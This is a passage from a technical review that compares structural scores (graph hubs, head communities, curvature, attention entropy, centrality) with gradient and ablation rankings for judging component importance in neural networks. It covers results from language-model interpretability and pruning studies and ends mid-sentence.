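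Neither ranking depends on what later layers do with the units. With the same activations and the same graph, deleting p changes nothing if the network's output is q + r + s, but p is the only unit that matters if the output is p alone. Degree can predict importance only if training tends to make later layers rely on well-connected units. There is some reason to expect the opposite, because a unit that correlates with many others carries information that they carry too (here p = q + r), so the network might manage without it.

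### Hubs in language models

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built correlation graphs for models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For their most prominent result, they trained simple predictors to estimate how well a model predicts a given text. Predictors given the text's whole graph explained 85–91% of the variance in three small models, compared with 39–43% for those given activations. So correlations among units carry a lot of information about how well the model predicts a text, but this result doesn't rank any units.

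A second experiment does test a ranking. Zheng and colleagues zeroed 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP units. The smallest model has 896 of them, so 1% is about nine. Many components write to the same coordinate, so a hub in this experiment isn't a single component an engineer could delete.

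Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while zeroing those with the highest activation or the highest degree lowered it by at least 20%. In all five models, accuracy fell more when the coordinates were chosen by degree than by activation. Choosing by degree lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. The drop may be bigger in larger models only because they start with higher accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, and these models normally score from roughly 48% to 80%. If the drops are shares of the intact accuracy, zeroing the highest-degree coordinates left every model at about the 25% expected from guessing.

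Degree therefore beat both chance and activation size, but Zheng and colleagues compared it with no other measures. They didn't zero the 1% of neurons with the highest gradient scores, or the 1% whose individual removal does the most damage. They had at least some of the data for the second comparison, because they had fixed individual neurons in the smallest model at set values, including zero. One neuron's activation affected answers to science and engineering questions 3.57 times as much as answers to social science questions. They don't report whether neurons with large effects also had high degree.

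Mostly the same neurons are hubs from text to text. Of the 50 neurons with the highest average degree, nearly 40 were hubs in every graph. A researcher could compute the ranking once and reuse it, but a fixed ranking can't be right for behaviours that depend on different neurons, and the science neuron suggests that some do.

### Hubs in vision-language models

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, repeated the test in models that answer questions about images. For each image and question, they zeroed the top 1% of neurons in one layer, chosen by degree, by activation magnitude or at random. Zeroing the neurons with the highest degree lowered accuracy the most on both sets of questions and in both models, InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They report the comparison only for the layers where the effect was strongest, layer 11 of the first model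 and layer 0 of the second, so degree's lead may be smaller or absent in other layers. This study also left out gradient scores and single-neuron ablation.

He and colleagues also tested whether a strong link matters in itself. They took a strongly linked pair of neurons and replaced one neuron's activation with its partner's, with its partner's reversed in sign, or with random values. Copying the partner did little harm, random values did more, and the reversed activation did the most. They conclude that the relation between the two neurons matters, but redundancy would produce the same result. If two neurons have nearly the same activations, copying one onto the other changes almost nothing, whether or not the network uses the link.

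Another of their experiments raises a doubt about both hub studies. When they scaled the activations of a few hubs up or down, even small changes in either direction lowered accuracy substantially, so accuracy seems to depend on these neurons staying within a narrow range. If a hub's activation is normally far from zero, zeroing it pushes it well outside that range, and the damage includes the spoofing that Li and Janson found to be most of the effect of zero ablation. The problem is worse for correlation graphs. The correlation formula subtracts each unit's average, so degree depends only on how a unit's activation varies, but zeroing the unit also removes the average. Mean ablation would match the degree score better, but neither study reports it.

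### Communities of heads

Wang used the weights to group heads into communities, whereas Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped them by activity. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any position, and marked the head as focused if that share was above the head's median. Xu then used logistic regression to predict whether each head was focused from the states of all the others. The coefficients, called couplings, measure how two heads vary together after controlling for the rest. They are stricter than correlations, which can link two heads merely because both vary with a third. Finally, Xu used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities.

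Xu tested a community by zeroing all its heads and comparing the rise in loss with that from zeroing each of five random sets of the same size. In all four tests on ordinary transformers (OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, each on artificial copying sequences and on natural text), zeroing the community raised the loss more than zeroing any of the random sets. With five controls, a randomly chosen community would beat all of them one time in six, so a single such result is weak evidence. Four would occur by chance about once in 1,300 times if the tests were independent.

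The size of the effects is less clear. The community that Xu considers the cleanest consists of five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B. Removing them raised the loss on copying by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from that layer. But the intact model completed only 20 of the 2,000 sequences correctly, and the ablated model completed 5, so it is hard to identify a copying circuit from this test. Some of the other results depended heavily on the metric. In Pythia 1B on natural text, the community was 1.95 standard deviations from the controls when measured by loss and 52.5 when measured by the correct token's logit. A standard deviation estimated from five controls is also unreliable, and Xu attributes one result of 36 standard deviations to unusually similar controls.

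The fifth test was on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral. Clustering all the examples together recovered nothing useful. Xu then clustered separately within groups of examples routed to similar experts. The best match between the communities and known types of head was 3.05 standard deviations better than with random groups. However, ablating the selected community improved the model's loss. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same input, even if the output doesn't depend on them.

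The procedure also relies on prior knowledge. Xu already had labels for many heads, based on which positions they attend to, and used them to choose the number of clusters and which community to ablate. He didn't test whether ablating heads chosen by the labels alone, or by gradient scores, would do as much damage.

### How varied a head's output is

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu scores heads one at a time, by how much their output varies between examples. He collects a head's output on 2,000 examples into a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The participation ratio is

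PR = exp(−the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / (the sum of all σ²)

PR measures how many directions a head effectively uses. If two directions have equal shares, PR is 2, and if the shares are 90% and 10%, PR is 1.38. A head that always reads the same position writes nearly the same thing every time, so its PR is close to 1. A head that looks up different information in each example has a higher PR.

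Xu trained a small model, with 8 layers of 16 heads, on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task. In this task, the text mentions a secret code word, which the model must later repeat. While the model was learning to do this, the PR of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to more than 20, and no other head's PR rose as much. Xu then ablated these four heads.

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy on the retrieval task |
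|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 |

Removing the four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.692, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Removing head 3 alone did no more damage than removing a random set of heads from the same layer, so a ranking by single ablation could easily have left it out. This is some of the best evidence that a structural score can find a group of components whose importance single ablation underestimates. The evidence would be stronger if Xu had also ablated each of the remaining heads alone and then removed the top four by that ranking.

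The score did less well in a second copy of the model, trained from a different random starting point, where it missed a group of heads that mattered at least as much as the group it selected. Removing the four heads it selected, all in the last two layers, lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer, which it had not selected in this copy, lowered accuracy to 0.251.

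The ranking also became less useful in larger models. In Pythia 410M, Xu used attention patterns to find 11 heads whose joint removal eliminated copying, but only three of them were in the top 30 by participation ratio summed over training. In models with about a billion parameters, most of the top-ranked heads were general-purpose ones in the first two layers. Xu therefore treats the score as a first filter and uses attention patterns to find the heads for a particular task. The ranking requires checkpoints saved during training, which many developers don't release.

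The effect of removing random heads varied widely in Pythia 1B, one of the larger models. Removing one random set raised copying accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing each of eight other random sets, drawn from the same layers, gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Comparing a selected group with a single random set is therefore weak evidence of the group's importance.

### Rankings that failed

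A structural score can also find heads that have a clear, meaningful pattern but don't matter. In his study of communities, Xu found that at one point in training, heads that attend to the previous token had sharp attention and a high participation ratio, but removing them did no special damage.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found a larger failure in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Biologists hoped that its attention between genes would show which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory links, then removed the top heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes change when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that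 a gene that changes scores higher than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing the top-ranked heads caused no statistically significant drop, but removing random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. The drop for random heads was only 0.007, though it was consistent across the 280 suppressed genes. A failed intervention is a hard explanation to support, because removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

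The choice of target may explain the contradiction. The baseline AUROC of 0.704 is also the figure Kendiukhov gives for attention in layer 13 of the model's 18 layers. If the ablation test reads its predictions from that layer, removing anything later can't affect them. Consistent with this, AUROC stayed at exactly 0.704 after removing all the heads in layer 14, and after removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. Attention recovers known regulation best in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect this measure, while most random heads come earlier. If so, the experiment shows that the ranking doesn't predict importance for this one measurement, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's final output, where the top-ranked heads had the larger effect.

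The failure in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables, is smaller but easier to interpret. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of each head's attention. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few inputs, which people often take as a sign that the head does something specific and therefore important. In the first layer, two of the three heads they studied had the same normalised entropy of 0.22 on a task that involved multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Removing one had the largest effect of any head in any layer, at 0.076 standard deviations, while removing the other had almost no effect.

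In the same experiment, the heads' measured importance depended on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues restored a head's normal activation in a corrupted run (patching), all three heads had similar peak effects, from 0.196 to 0.228 standard deviations. When they ablated heads instead, one head's largest effect was about five times that of either of the others. That head's ablation effect peaked in the first layer, but its patching effect peaked six layers later. The researchers used only two artificial datasets, so they can't say how often entropy is misleading, but one pair of heads is enough to show that concentrated attention doesn't guarantee importance.

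### Scoring what a head writes

Attention shows where a head reads but not what it does with the information. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) proposes a score, LOCOS, that measures both. It uses neither gradients nor interventions, but it isn't a graph measure and requires choosing a correct answer.

They tested it on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a long text and asks a question whose answer requires understanding the fact, not just copying a matching word. For example, a model may have to answer "Yuki" after reading a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. The contribution that a head makes to the answer by reading position j is

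contribution(j) = α(j) × u · Wv(j)

where α(j) is the share of attention on the position, v(j) is what the head reads there, W is the matrix that turns this into the head's output, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. This is the head's direct effect, divided among the positions it reads. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the passage with the fact and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. A head can give the passage 30% of its attention and still score near zero if it writes nothing in the direction of the answer, while another that gives it 8% can score highly.

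Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B by fixing each head's query at its average, so the heads could no longer adjust which tokens they attended to. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of the correct answer.

| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same contrast using attention alone | 0.148 |
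| Heads that copy words in a literal retrieval task | 0.292 |
| Heads that copy words in NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling up to 50 random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. With the LOCOS heads disabled, the model still recalled facts from training and did arithmetic at its normal level, so the damage wasn't general. The comparison with attention-only selection is the most informative, because that method differs from LOCOS only in ignoring what the head writes. LOCOS did more damage in three of the six models tested and about the same in two. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage, leaving a score of 0.118 compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

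One objection is that the test is circular, since removing heads that write towards the answer will make the answer less likely. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as writing towards the answer from text outside the passage. This did no more damage than disabling random heads. The control is only partly convincing, because a head can also get a negative score by writing against the answer when it reads the passage, and removing such a head should help the model.

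LOCOS and activation patching agree poorly on individual heads, sharing two of their top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Saha Roy's test of direct effects had a similar result. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their heads as important collectively, not individually, which fits the collapse when they disabled 50 together. However, they didn't disable the 50 heads ranked highest by activation patching or by a gradient score, so we don't know whether either would have predicted the collapse as well.

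## Does success at pruning show that a structural score is better?

Most of the experiments on hubs, communities and attention patterns compared a structural ranking only with random choices, not with gradient or ablation rankings. Pruning research makes some of these missing comparisons. Researchers score the parts of one trained network in several ways, permanently remove the same share of parts (the sparsity) from the bottom of each ranking, and compare the accuracy of the networks that remain. Structural scores have won some of these comparisons, including one against gradients. How strongly a win supports a structural score as a measure of importance depends on which scores it beat and whether the researchers retrained the network before measuring its accuracy. The evidence is also limited because pruning tests only the bottom of a ranking.

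### Graph curvature against gradients

Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, removed single connections from image classifiers without any retraining. Their score comes from a branch of geometry that analysts also use to find bottlenecks in road networks. It works as follows:

1. Treat the network as a graph in which a connection with weight w has length 1/|w|, so strong connections are short.
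2. Take a connection from neuron u to neuron v and run one input. Spread one unit of mass over the neurons that feed u, with more on the most active ones, and another unit over the neurons that v feeds.
3. Find W, the lowest average cost of moving the first distribution onto the second along the graph's shortest paths.
4. Compare W with the length d of the connection itself:

curvature = 1 − W/d

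5. Keep the connection's lowest curvature over all the inputs, and prune from the highest curvature down.

Negative curvature means the neighbours are further apart than the connection is long, so the connection acts as a bridge between them. In networks with the max(0, x) nonlinearity, if either neuron is inactive, d counts as infinite and the curvature takes its highest value. The published version leaves most of the mass on u and v themselves and takes a limit, which changes the scale but not the general pattern.

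Suppose two connections have similar surroundings, with W = 6 for both. A weight of 0.5 gives a length of 2 and a curvature of −2, while a weight of 0.1 gives a length of 10 and a curvature of 0.4. So the score still depends heavily on weight size, with adjustments for activity and surroundings.

Tan and colleagues trained 15 small and medium-sized networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They compared curvature with weight size, SNIP (weight times gradient), SynFlow (a gradient method that needs no data) and SparseGPT (which uses second derivatives). On the digits, curvature did about as well as weight size and better than the other methods. On the photographs, curvature usually let them remove more connections before accuracy fell, with a large margin on CIFAR-100. Weight size became much more competitive when they trained with a stronger penalty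 on large weights, which fits what Dixit and colleagues found about such penalties.

The structural score did beat SNIP, a gradient score, but SNIP may be a weak baseline. It was designed for untrained networks, and it adds up the gradients from different examples before taking the absolute value. In a trained network those gradients nearly cancel. The head score of Michel and colleagues avoids this problem by taking the absolute value on each input first. The comparison included neither a gradient score of that kind nor a ranking by ablation.

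Curvature also lacks two usual advantages of a structural score, which are that it needs only the weights and is quick to compute. A version computed from the weights alone did much worse than versions that also used activations. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full method took 1,061 seconds per example, so the ten examples used in the experiments would take nearly three hours. SNIP took 0.27 seconds. Removing small weights first, until accuracy had dropped by 2.5 points, eliminated 43.6% of the parameters and cut curvature's time per example to 675 seconds. Switching to curvature after that worked about as well as using it from the start, which suggests that curvature's advantage comes from the harder choices among the remaining weights.

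### Gradient scores for heads, with and without entropy

In language models, the simplest structural score is a much worse guide to pruning than gradients are. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) pruned attention heads from BERT and measured its average score on eight language-understanding tasks. The intact model scored 86.8.

| Heads removed | Random | Smallest weights first | Most concentrated attention first | Lowest gradient score first | Lowest combined score first |
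|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 72.4 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Choosing which heads to prune by the size of their weights was much worse than choosing them at random. This may be because weight sizes differ between layers, so pruning from a single ranking of all 144 heads could remove almost every head from some layers. Molchanov and colleagues had a similar problem with raw gradient scores until they rescaled the scores layer by layer.

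The last column is the method that Choi and colleagues propose. It adds a structural term to the gradient score of Michel and colleagues:

combined score = α × gradient score + (1 − α) × (1 − attention entropy)

where they rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The second term protects heads with concentrated attention, which have low entropy. They added it after noticing that gradient pruning removed some heads that attended strongly to the words that decide a sentence's sentiment.

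The combination gains 0.1, 0.7 and 1.9 points over gradients alone at the three sparsities. More than half of the gain at 50% sparsity comes from one task, CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. Choi and colleagues also tune α for each task and sparsity. Since an α close to 1 gives almost the plain gradient score, tuning gives the combination many chances to beat gradients alone with little risk of doing worse. The method did help in other models, with gains over gradients of up to 10.5% in relative accuracy on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

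They didn't test entropy alone in the direction their score uses it. The entropy baseline in the table removes concentrated heads first, whereas the combined score keeps them. At 30% and 50% pruning, this baseline did more damage than random removal, so concentrated heads tend to matter more than the average head in BERT. However, Gupta and colleagues found two heads in TabPFN with equal entropy and very unequal effects. Entropy seems to be a weak signal that can slightly improve a gradient score rather than replace it.

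### Singular values with a neuron deleted

Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *LILA*, prune MLP neurons from language models using the weights alone. Their main score measures how much a layer's singular values change when they delete one neuron's incoming weights. They take the absolute values of the incoming weights, with one row per neuron, and find the 50 largest singular values of this matrix. Then they delete row j, find the 50 largest again, and compare the two lists:

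score(j) = the largest difference, over all thresholds t, between the share of singular values at or below t before and after the deletion

Statisticians call this the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The idea is that deleting a redundant neuron should leave the list nearly unchanged. A second version, Split, puts positive and negative weights in separate columns instead of taking absolute values.

But the score as defined can't rank the neurons. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, deleting one row can't lower any singular value below the next one on the original list. The number of values at or below any threshold therefore rises by at most one, so each neuron scores either 0 or 1/50. With absolute weights, deleting any row that isn't all zeros lowers the largest singular value, so every neuron scores exactly 1/50.

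The problem shows up in a layer with four neurons, three with incoming weights (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The layer's singular values are 1.73 and 1. Deleting one of the three duplicates changes them to 1.41 and 1. Deleting the fourth neuron, the only one that reads the second input, changes them to 1.73 and 0. The distance counts how many values cross a threshold and ignores how far they move. In both cases one of the two values crosses some threshold, so both neurons score 1/2.

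Behera and colleagues compute the singular values with a randomised approximation, whose errors could produce differences between neurons. Otherwise, the order depends on how the code breaks ties. Either would make the method close to random pruning. But some of their results suggest otherwise. Accuracy falls sharply, they report, when they remove the highest-scored neurons first. They also measured how strongly the output of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, responds to changes in the weights. This sensitivity rose to 3.1 times its original value after pruning with the Split version and to 47 times after random pruning. The code may differ from the definition. They don't report accuracy after random pruning, which would help settle the question.

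Their accuracy results for LLaMA-2-7B are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks, without fine-tuning. The intact model scored 69.0%.

| Method | Data used for pruning | 20% sparsity | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILA, absolute weights | none | 61.5 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| LILA, Split | none | 62.7 | 57.2 | 57.6 |
| PruneNet | none, but trains a separate network to choose | 61.7 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
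| Wanda | 128 samples of Wikipedia text | 62.2 | 56.0 | 51.2 |
| SliceGPT | 1,024 samples of Wikipedia text | 58.2 | 55.5 | 51.5 |
| SliceGPT | 1,024 samples of instructions and answers | 63.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 |

LILA compares well with most of these methods here, but on Phi-2 it lost to PruneNet by 4.7 to 9.1 points. The methods also differ in what they remove and how much. Wanda removes single weights, and at a nominal 20%, LILA removes 12.0% of all the model's parameters while SliceGPT removes 9.4%. None of the methods in the table ranks the same neurons by gradient or ablation, so the results are weak evidence on whether a structural score is better than either. LILA's main score took 70.5 minutes to compute for this model, which is longer than a gradient score would need.

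### High variance as a sign of importance

The two SliceGPT rows in the table use the same method with different text. SliceGPT runs the calibration text through the model, applies principal component analysis to the activations, and deletes the directions with the least variance. Using variance as a stand-in for importance is common, and it has an obvious weakness. Suppose later layers compute

output = 10u + 0.1v

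where u has a standard deviation of 1 and v has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of v is 100 times that of u, so a variance ranking deletes u first. But u moves the output by about 10 and v by about 1. Variance describes the signal that a component sends, and the effect also depends on the weights that receive it.

Accuracy after pruning also depends on the calibration text. Replacing Wikipedia articles with instructions and answers raised SliceGPT's accuracy by 5.4 to 6.4 points on LLaMA-2-7B. That is more than the gap between most of the methods in the table, and enough to move SliceGPT from below LILA to above it.

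Variance gives some indication of which directions matter. In the experiments on the coupling map, deleting the two directions of greatest variance badly damaged predictions on ordinary text. But pruning removes the directions with the least variance, and these can still have a large effect if later layers amplify them.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Engineers usually fine-tune a pruned network before using it, but this makes the comparison between scores less informative, because the remaining parts can learn to compensate for the deleted ones. Behera and colleagues therefore measured accuracy both before and after one epoch of fine-tuning on 8,000 instructions and answers. They also tested a second score, the residual, which measures how badly a simplified version of the weight matrix reproduces a neuron's weights. They built the simplified matrix using either a factorisation restricted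 to non-negative numbers or one based on singular values. The results are for LLaMA-2-7B at 25% sparsity, where random guessing would give 35% accuracy.

| Score | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Change in singular values, absolute weights | 57.8 | 61.9 |
| Residual, absolute weights, non-negative factors | 38.2 | 57.5 |
| Residual, weights scaled by activity, non-negative factors | 54.2 | 60.8 |
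| Residual, weights scaled by activity, singular-value factors | 38.9 | 60.6 |

The second score left the model almost unusable, 19.6 points behind the first, but fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 4.4 points. The last two rows differed by 15.3 points before fine-tuning and by 0.2 afterwards. An engineer who looked only at the final column would conclude that the choice of factorisation made no difference.

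Fine-tuning can also reverse which score performs better. In Phi-2 at 25% sparsity, before fine-tuning, the singular-value score with activity-scaled weights led another of the paper's scores, based on the size of a neuron's weights in the simplified matrix, by 55.6% to 54.7%. After fine-tuning, it trailed by 63.2% to 65.0%. So a comparison made only after fine-tuning doesn't show which score had found the less important neurons in the original network.

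### Eigenvector centrality

Chowdhury, Katlariwala and Kashyap (2025), in *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning*, report only accuracy after fine-tuning. They link two neurons in a layer if the cosine similarity of their incoming weights exceeds a cutoff, and use the similarity as the strength of the link. A neuron's centrality is then high if it has strong links to other neurons with high centrality:

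λ × c(i) = the sum, over all neurons j linked to i, of similarity(i, j) × c(j)

where c is the list of centralities and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros (the largest eigenvalue). Search engines have ranked web pages in a similar way, on the principle that a page matters if important pages link to it.

The analogy is doubtful here because the links represent similarity, not influence. In the layer with three duplicates and one unique neuron, the duplicates each have a centrality of 0.58 and the unique neuron has 0. This method would therefore prune the only neuron that responds to its direction and keep all three duplicates, which is the opposite of what pruning should do if its purpose is to remove redundancy.

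Even so, the method did better than the alternatives. Chowdhury and colleagues used it to prune 30% of the neurons in VGG16, an image classifier, and then fine-tuned the network to recognise 102 species of flower. Accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 30.9% without pruning and 28.7% after pruning by weight size. On an easier set of five kinds of flower, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 80.4% without pruning and 80.5% after pruning by weight size.

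Their results at other sparsities suggest that the large gain more likely came from a smaller layer being easier to fine-tune on a small dataset, whichever neurons it contains. Accuracy on the 102 species was 46.8% with half of the neurons removed and 45.5% with 90% removed, both higher than with 30% removed. If the score worked by keeping the important neurons, accuracy should have fallen when six sevenths of the neurons kept at 30% removal were also removed. Pruning by weight size failed, which is some evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but they didn't include random pruning to the same size, which would be a more direct check. Most of these figures also come from only two runs.

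### Spectral distortion, with and without retraining

A better test is to remove parts and measure the damage immediately. Yongyu Wang (2026), a different Wang from the one who mapped the coupling between heads, ran this test alongside his pruning experiments in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*. His score measures how far a layer's nonlinearity separates a neuron from the neurons it resembled.

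For example, suppose one neuron's weighted sums on four inputs are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and another's are 7, 5, 3 and 1. The two lists have a correlation of 1. The nonlinearity max(0, x) turns the first list into 3, 1, 0 and 0 and leaves the second unchanged, and the correlation drops to 0.91. The score looks for changes like this across a whole layer:

1. Record every neuron's values before and after the nonlinearity on a set of inputs, and rescale each neuron's values to the same mean and spread.
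2. Build an input-side graph by linking each neuron to those with the most similar values before the nonlinearity. Build an output-side graph from the values afterwards.
3. Find the ways of assigning a number x(i) to each neuron that make this ratio largest:

R(x) = (the sum over input-side links of w(i, j) × (x(i) − x(j))²) / (the same sum over output-side links)

where w(i, j) is the strength of the link. A high ratio means that x differs between neurons that were similar before the nonlinearity but hardly differs between those that are similar after it.

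4. Score each neuron by how much these assignments differ, on average, between it and its input-side neighbours, giving more weight to assignments with a higher ratio.

The method needs data but no gradients or interventions. Like a hub's degree in a correlation graph, it does not account for what later layers do with the neuron.

Yongyu Wang tested the score on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, by temporarily removing small groups of neurons or channels and measuring accuracy without retraining. Removing high-scored groups lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing low-scored ones (p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹³). The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. He compared groups within the same layers, so differences between layers can't explain it. He didn't compare the score with weight size, activation size or gradients, any of which might have separated the groups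 just as well.

The pruning experiments show that the networks tolerate pruning, but not that this score is a good way to choose what to remove, because they didn't compare it with any other score, not even a random one. Removing about half of the parameters and then fine-tuning raised LeNet-5's accuracy on the digits from 93.3% to 94.1%, and raised that of AlexNet, a larger image classifier, from 68.6% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10. But LeNet-5 trained for one epoch before pruning and one after, and AlexNet for five before and five after. The pruned networks therefore had twice as much training as the originals, which could easily explain the improvement. In the language models, accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 93.0% to 87.7% when pruning removed 53% of TinyLlama's parameters, and from 91.9% to 82.3% when it removed 44% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's.

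### Harmless parts and vital parts

Even a fair pruning comparison without retraining tests only part of a ranking. Suppose a network has ten components, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, with the losses adding up. Score A puts the three components that can be removed without loss at the bottom but ranks the other seven in reverse order. Score B ranks everything correctly except that it swaps one of those three with the component whose removal loses 1 point.

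| | Accuracy lost at 30% sparsity | Rank correlation with true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.30 |
| Score B | 1 | 0.96 |

Score A does better at pruning, but a researcher who used it to find the most important component would pick one whose removal loses 1 point instead of 7. Pruning at higher sparsities would expose the error, since at 40% A would remove the most important component. Pruning at several sparsities therefore tests a ranking more thoroughly than pruning at one, but only up to the highest sparsity used.

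The opposite test removes the connections ranked most important first. When Tan and colleagues removed the connections with the most negative curvature first, accuracy collapsed abruptly, whereas removing most of the positive ones first had almost no effect. This is good evidence that curvature distinguishes the connections those networks need from the ones they can lose. It doesn't show that curvature does this better than other scores, because they didn't run the same test with those scores.

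Averaging results over tasks can also hide damage. When Yongyu Wang removed 40% of BERT's heads and MLP neurons and fine-tuned it for each task, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.9% on a task about whether a passage answers a question. On CoLA, the correlation between the model's grammatical judgments and the correct ones fell from 0.56 to 0.40. The average of these two results would look like a mild decline, and pruning guided by a score could achieve the best average while removing most of what one behaviour needs.

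At 25% sparsity in LLaMA-2-70B, LILA's Split version and SliceGPT each did better on one measure. Split scored 70.5% on the multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for SliceGPT. SliceGPT was better at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 4.60 compared with 5.72 for Split (lower is better, and the intact model's was 3.32). However, SliceGPT had an advantage in predicting this text because its calibration data came from the same collection.

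Measuring how often a pruned model agrees with the original can also be misleading. Choi and colleagues report that removing half of BERT's heads according to their combined score preserved 83.1% of its answers on CoLA, compared with 40.8% when using gradients alone. Removing the most concentrated heads first preserved 81.2%, but that model's CoLA score was exactly 50.0, on a scale where 50 appears to mean no correlation with the correct answers. It was probably giving every sentence the same answer instead of judging its grammar.

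## What would a fair comparison look like?

Removing components one at a time (single ablation) predicts its own results perfectly, so a fair comparison needs a target that none of the competing methods produced. An ideal study would score every component of one network by structure, ablation and gradients, then test how well each ranking predicts a separate outcome, such as the damage from removing new combinations of components. A limited search of preprints found no study that does all of this, though one may exist.

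### Weights, gradients and information on the same neurons

*Shannon observables* comes closest. It uses ten small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of five neurons. The researchers removed every neuron on its own and measured the fall in accuracy on test images. They compared these falls with six scores, which they had computed from the weights or the training images. One score, vulnerability, is the share of a layer's information about the digit that would be lost without the neuron:

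vulnerability(i) = I(neuron i; digit | the layer's other neurons) / I(all the layer's neurons; digit)

Here, I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the fall in accuracy.

| Score | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
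| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Average size of activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Vulnerability needs no gradients or interventions, and it beat the gradient score in every layer. But with only 50 neurons per layer, its lead over the next best score is clear only in layer 5. The scores were tested on how well they predicted the results of single ablation, so single ablation itself couldn't be compared with them. This target also favors vulnerability, because the same work includes a proof that vulnerability sets a minimum on the damage from ablation.

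The score would be hard to compute for larger layers. The researchers rounded each activation to one of eight levels, which gives five neurons 32,768 possible joint states. Ten neurons would have over a billion, far too many to estimate from the 60,000 training images.

A much larger comparison favoured gradients. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used several scores to pick the top five neurons in each layer for a prompt, then used tests of sufficiency and necessity to measure how many of 852,263 prompts the resulting groups covered. Multiplying the gradient by the standardised activation covered 9.04% of prompts, and the gradient alone covered 6.31%. All three scores without gradients did substantially worse, including one that multiplied a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights. The gradients had an advantage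 because the researchers computed them from the prediction that the groups had to explain, while the activation scores were computed without it. The comparison also left out a ranking by single ablation.

### Predicting the effect of joint removal

A set of components that nobody has yet removed together makes a better target. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call the task of predicting such removals component modelling. They give each component a weight w(i) for a particular input, and predict

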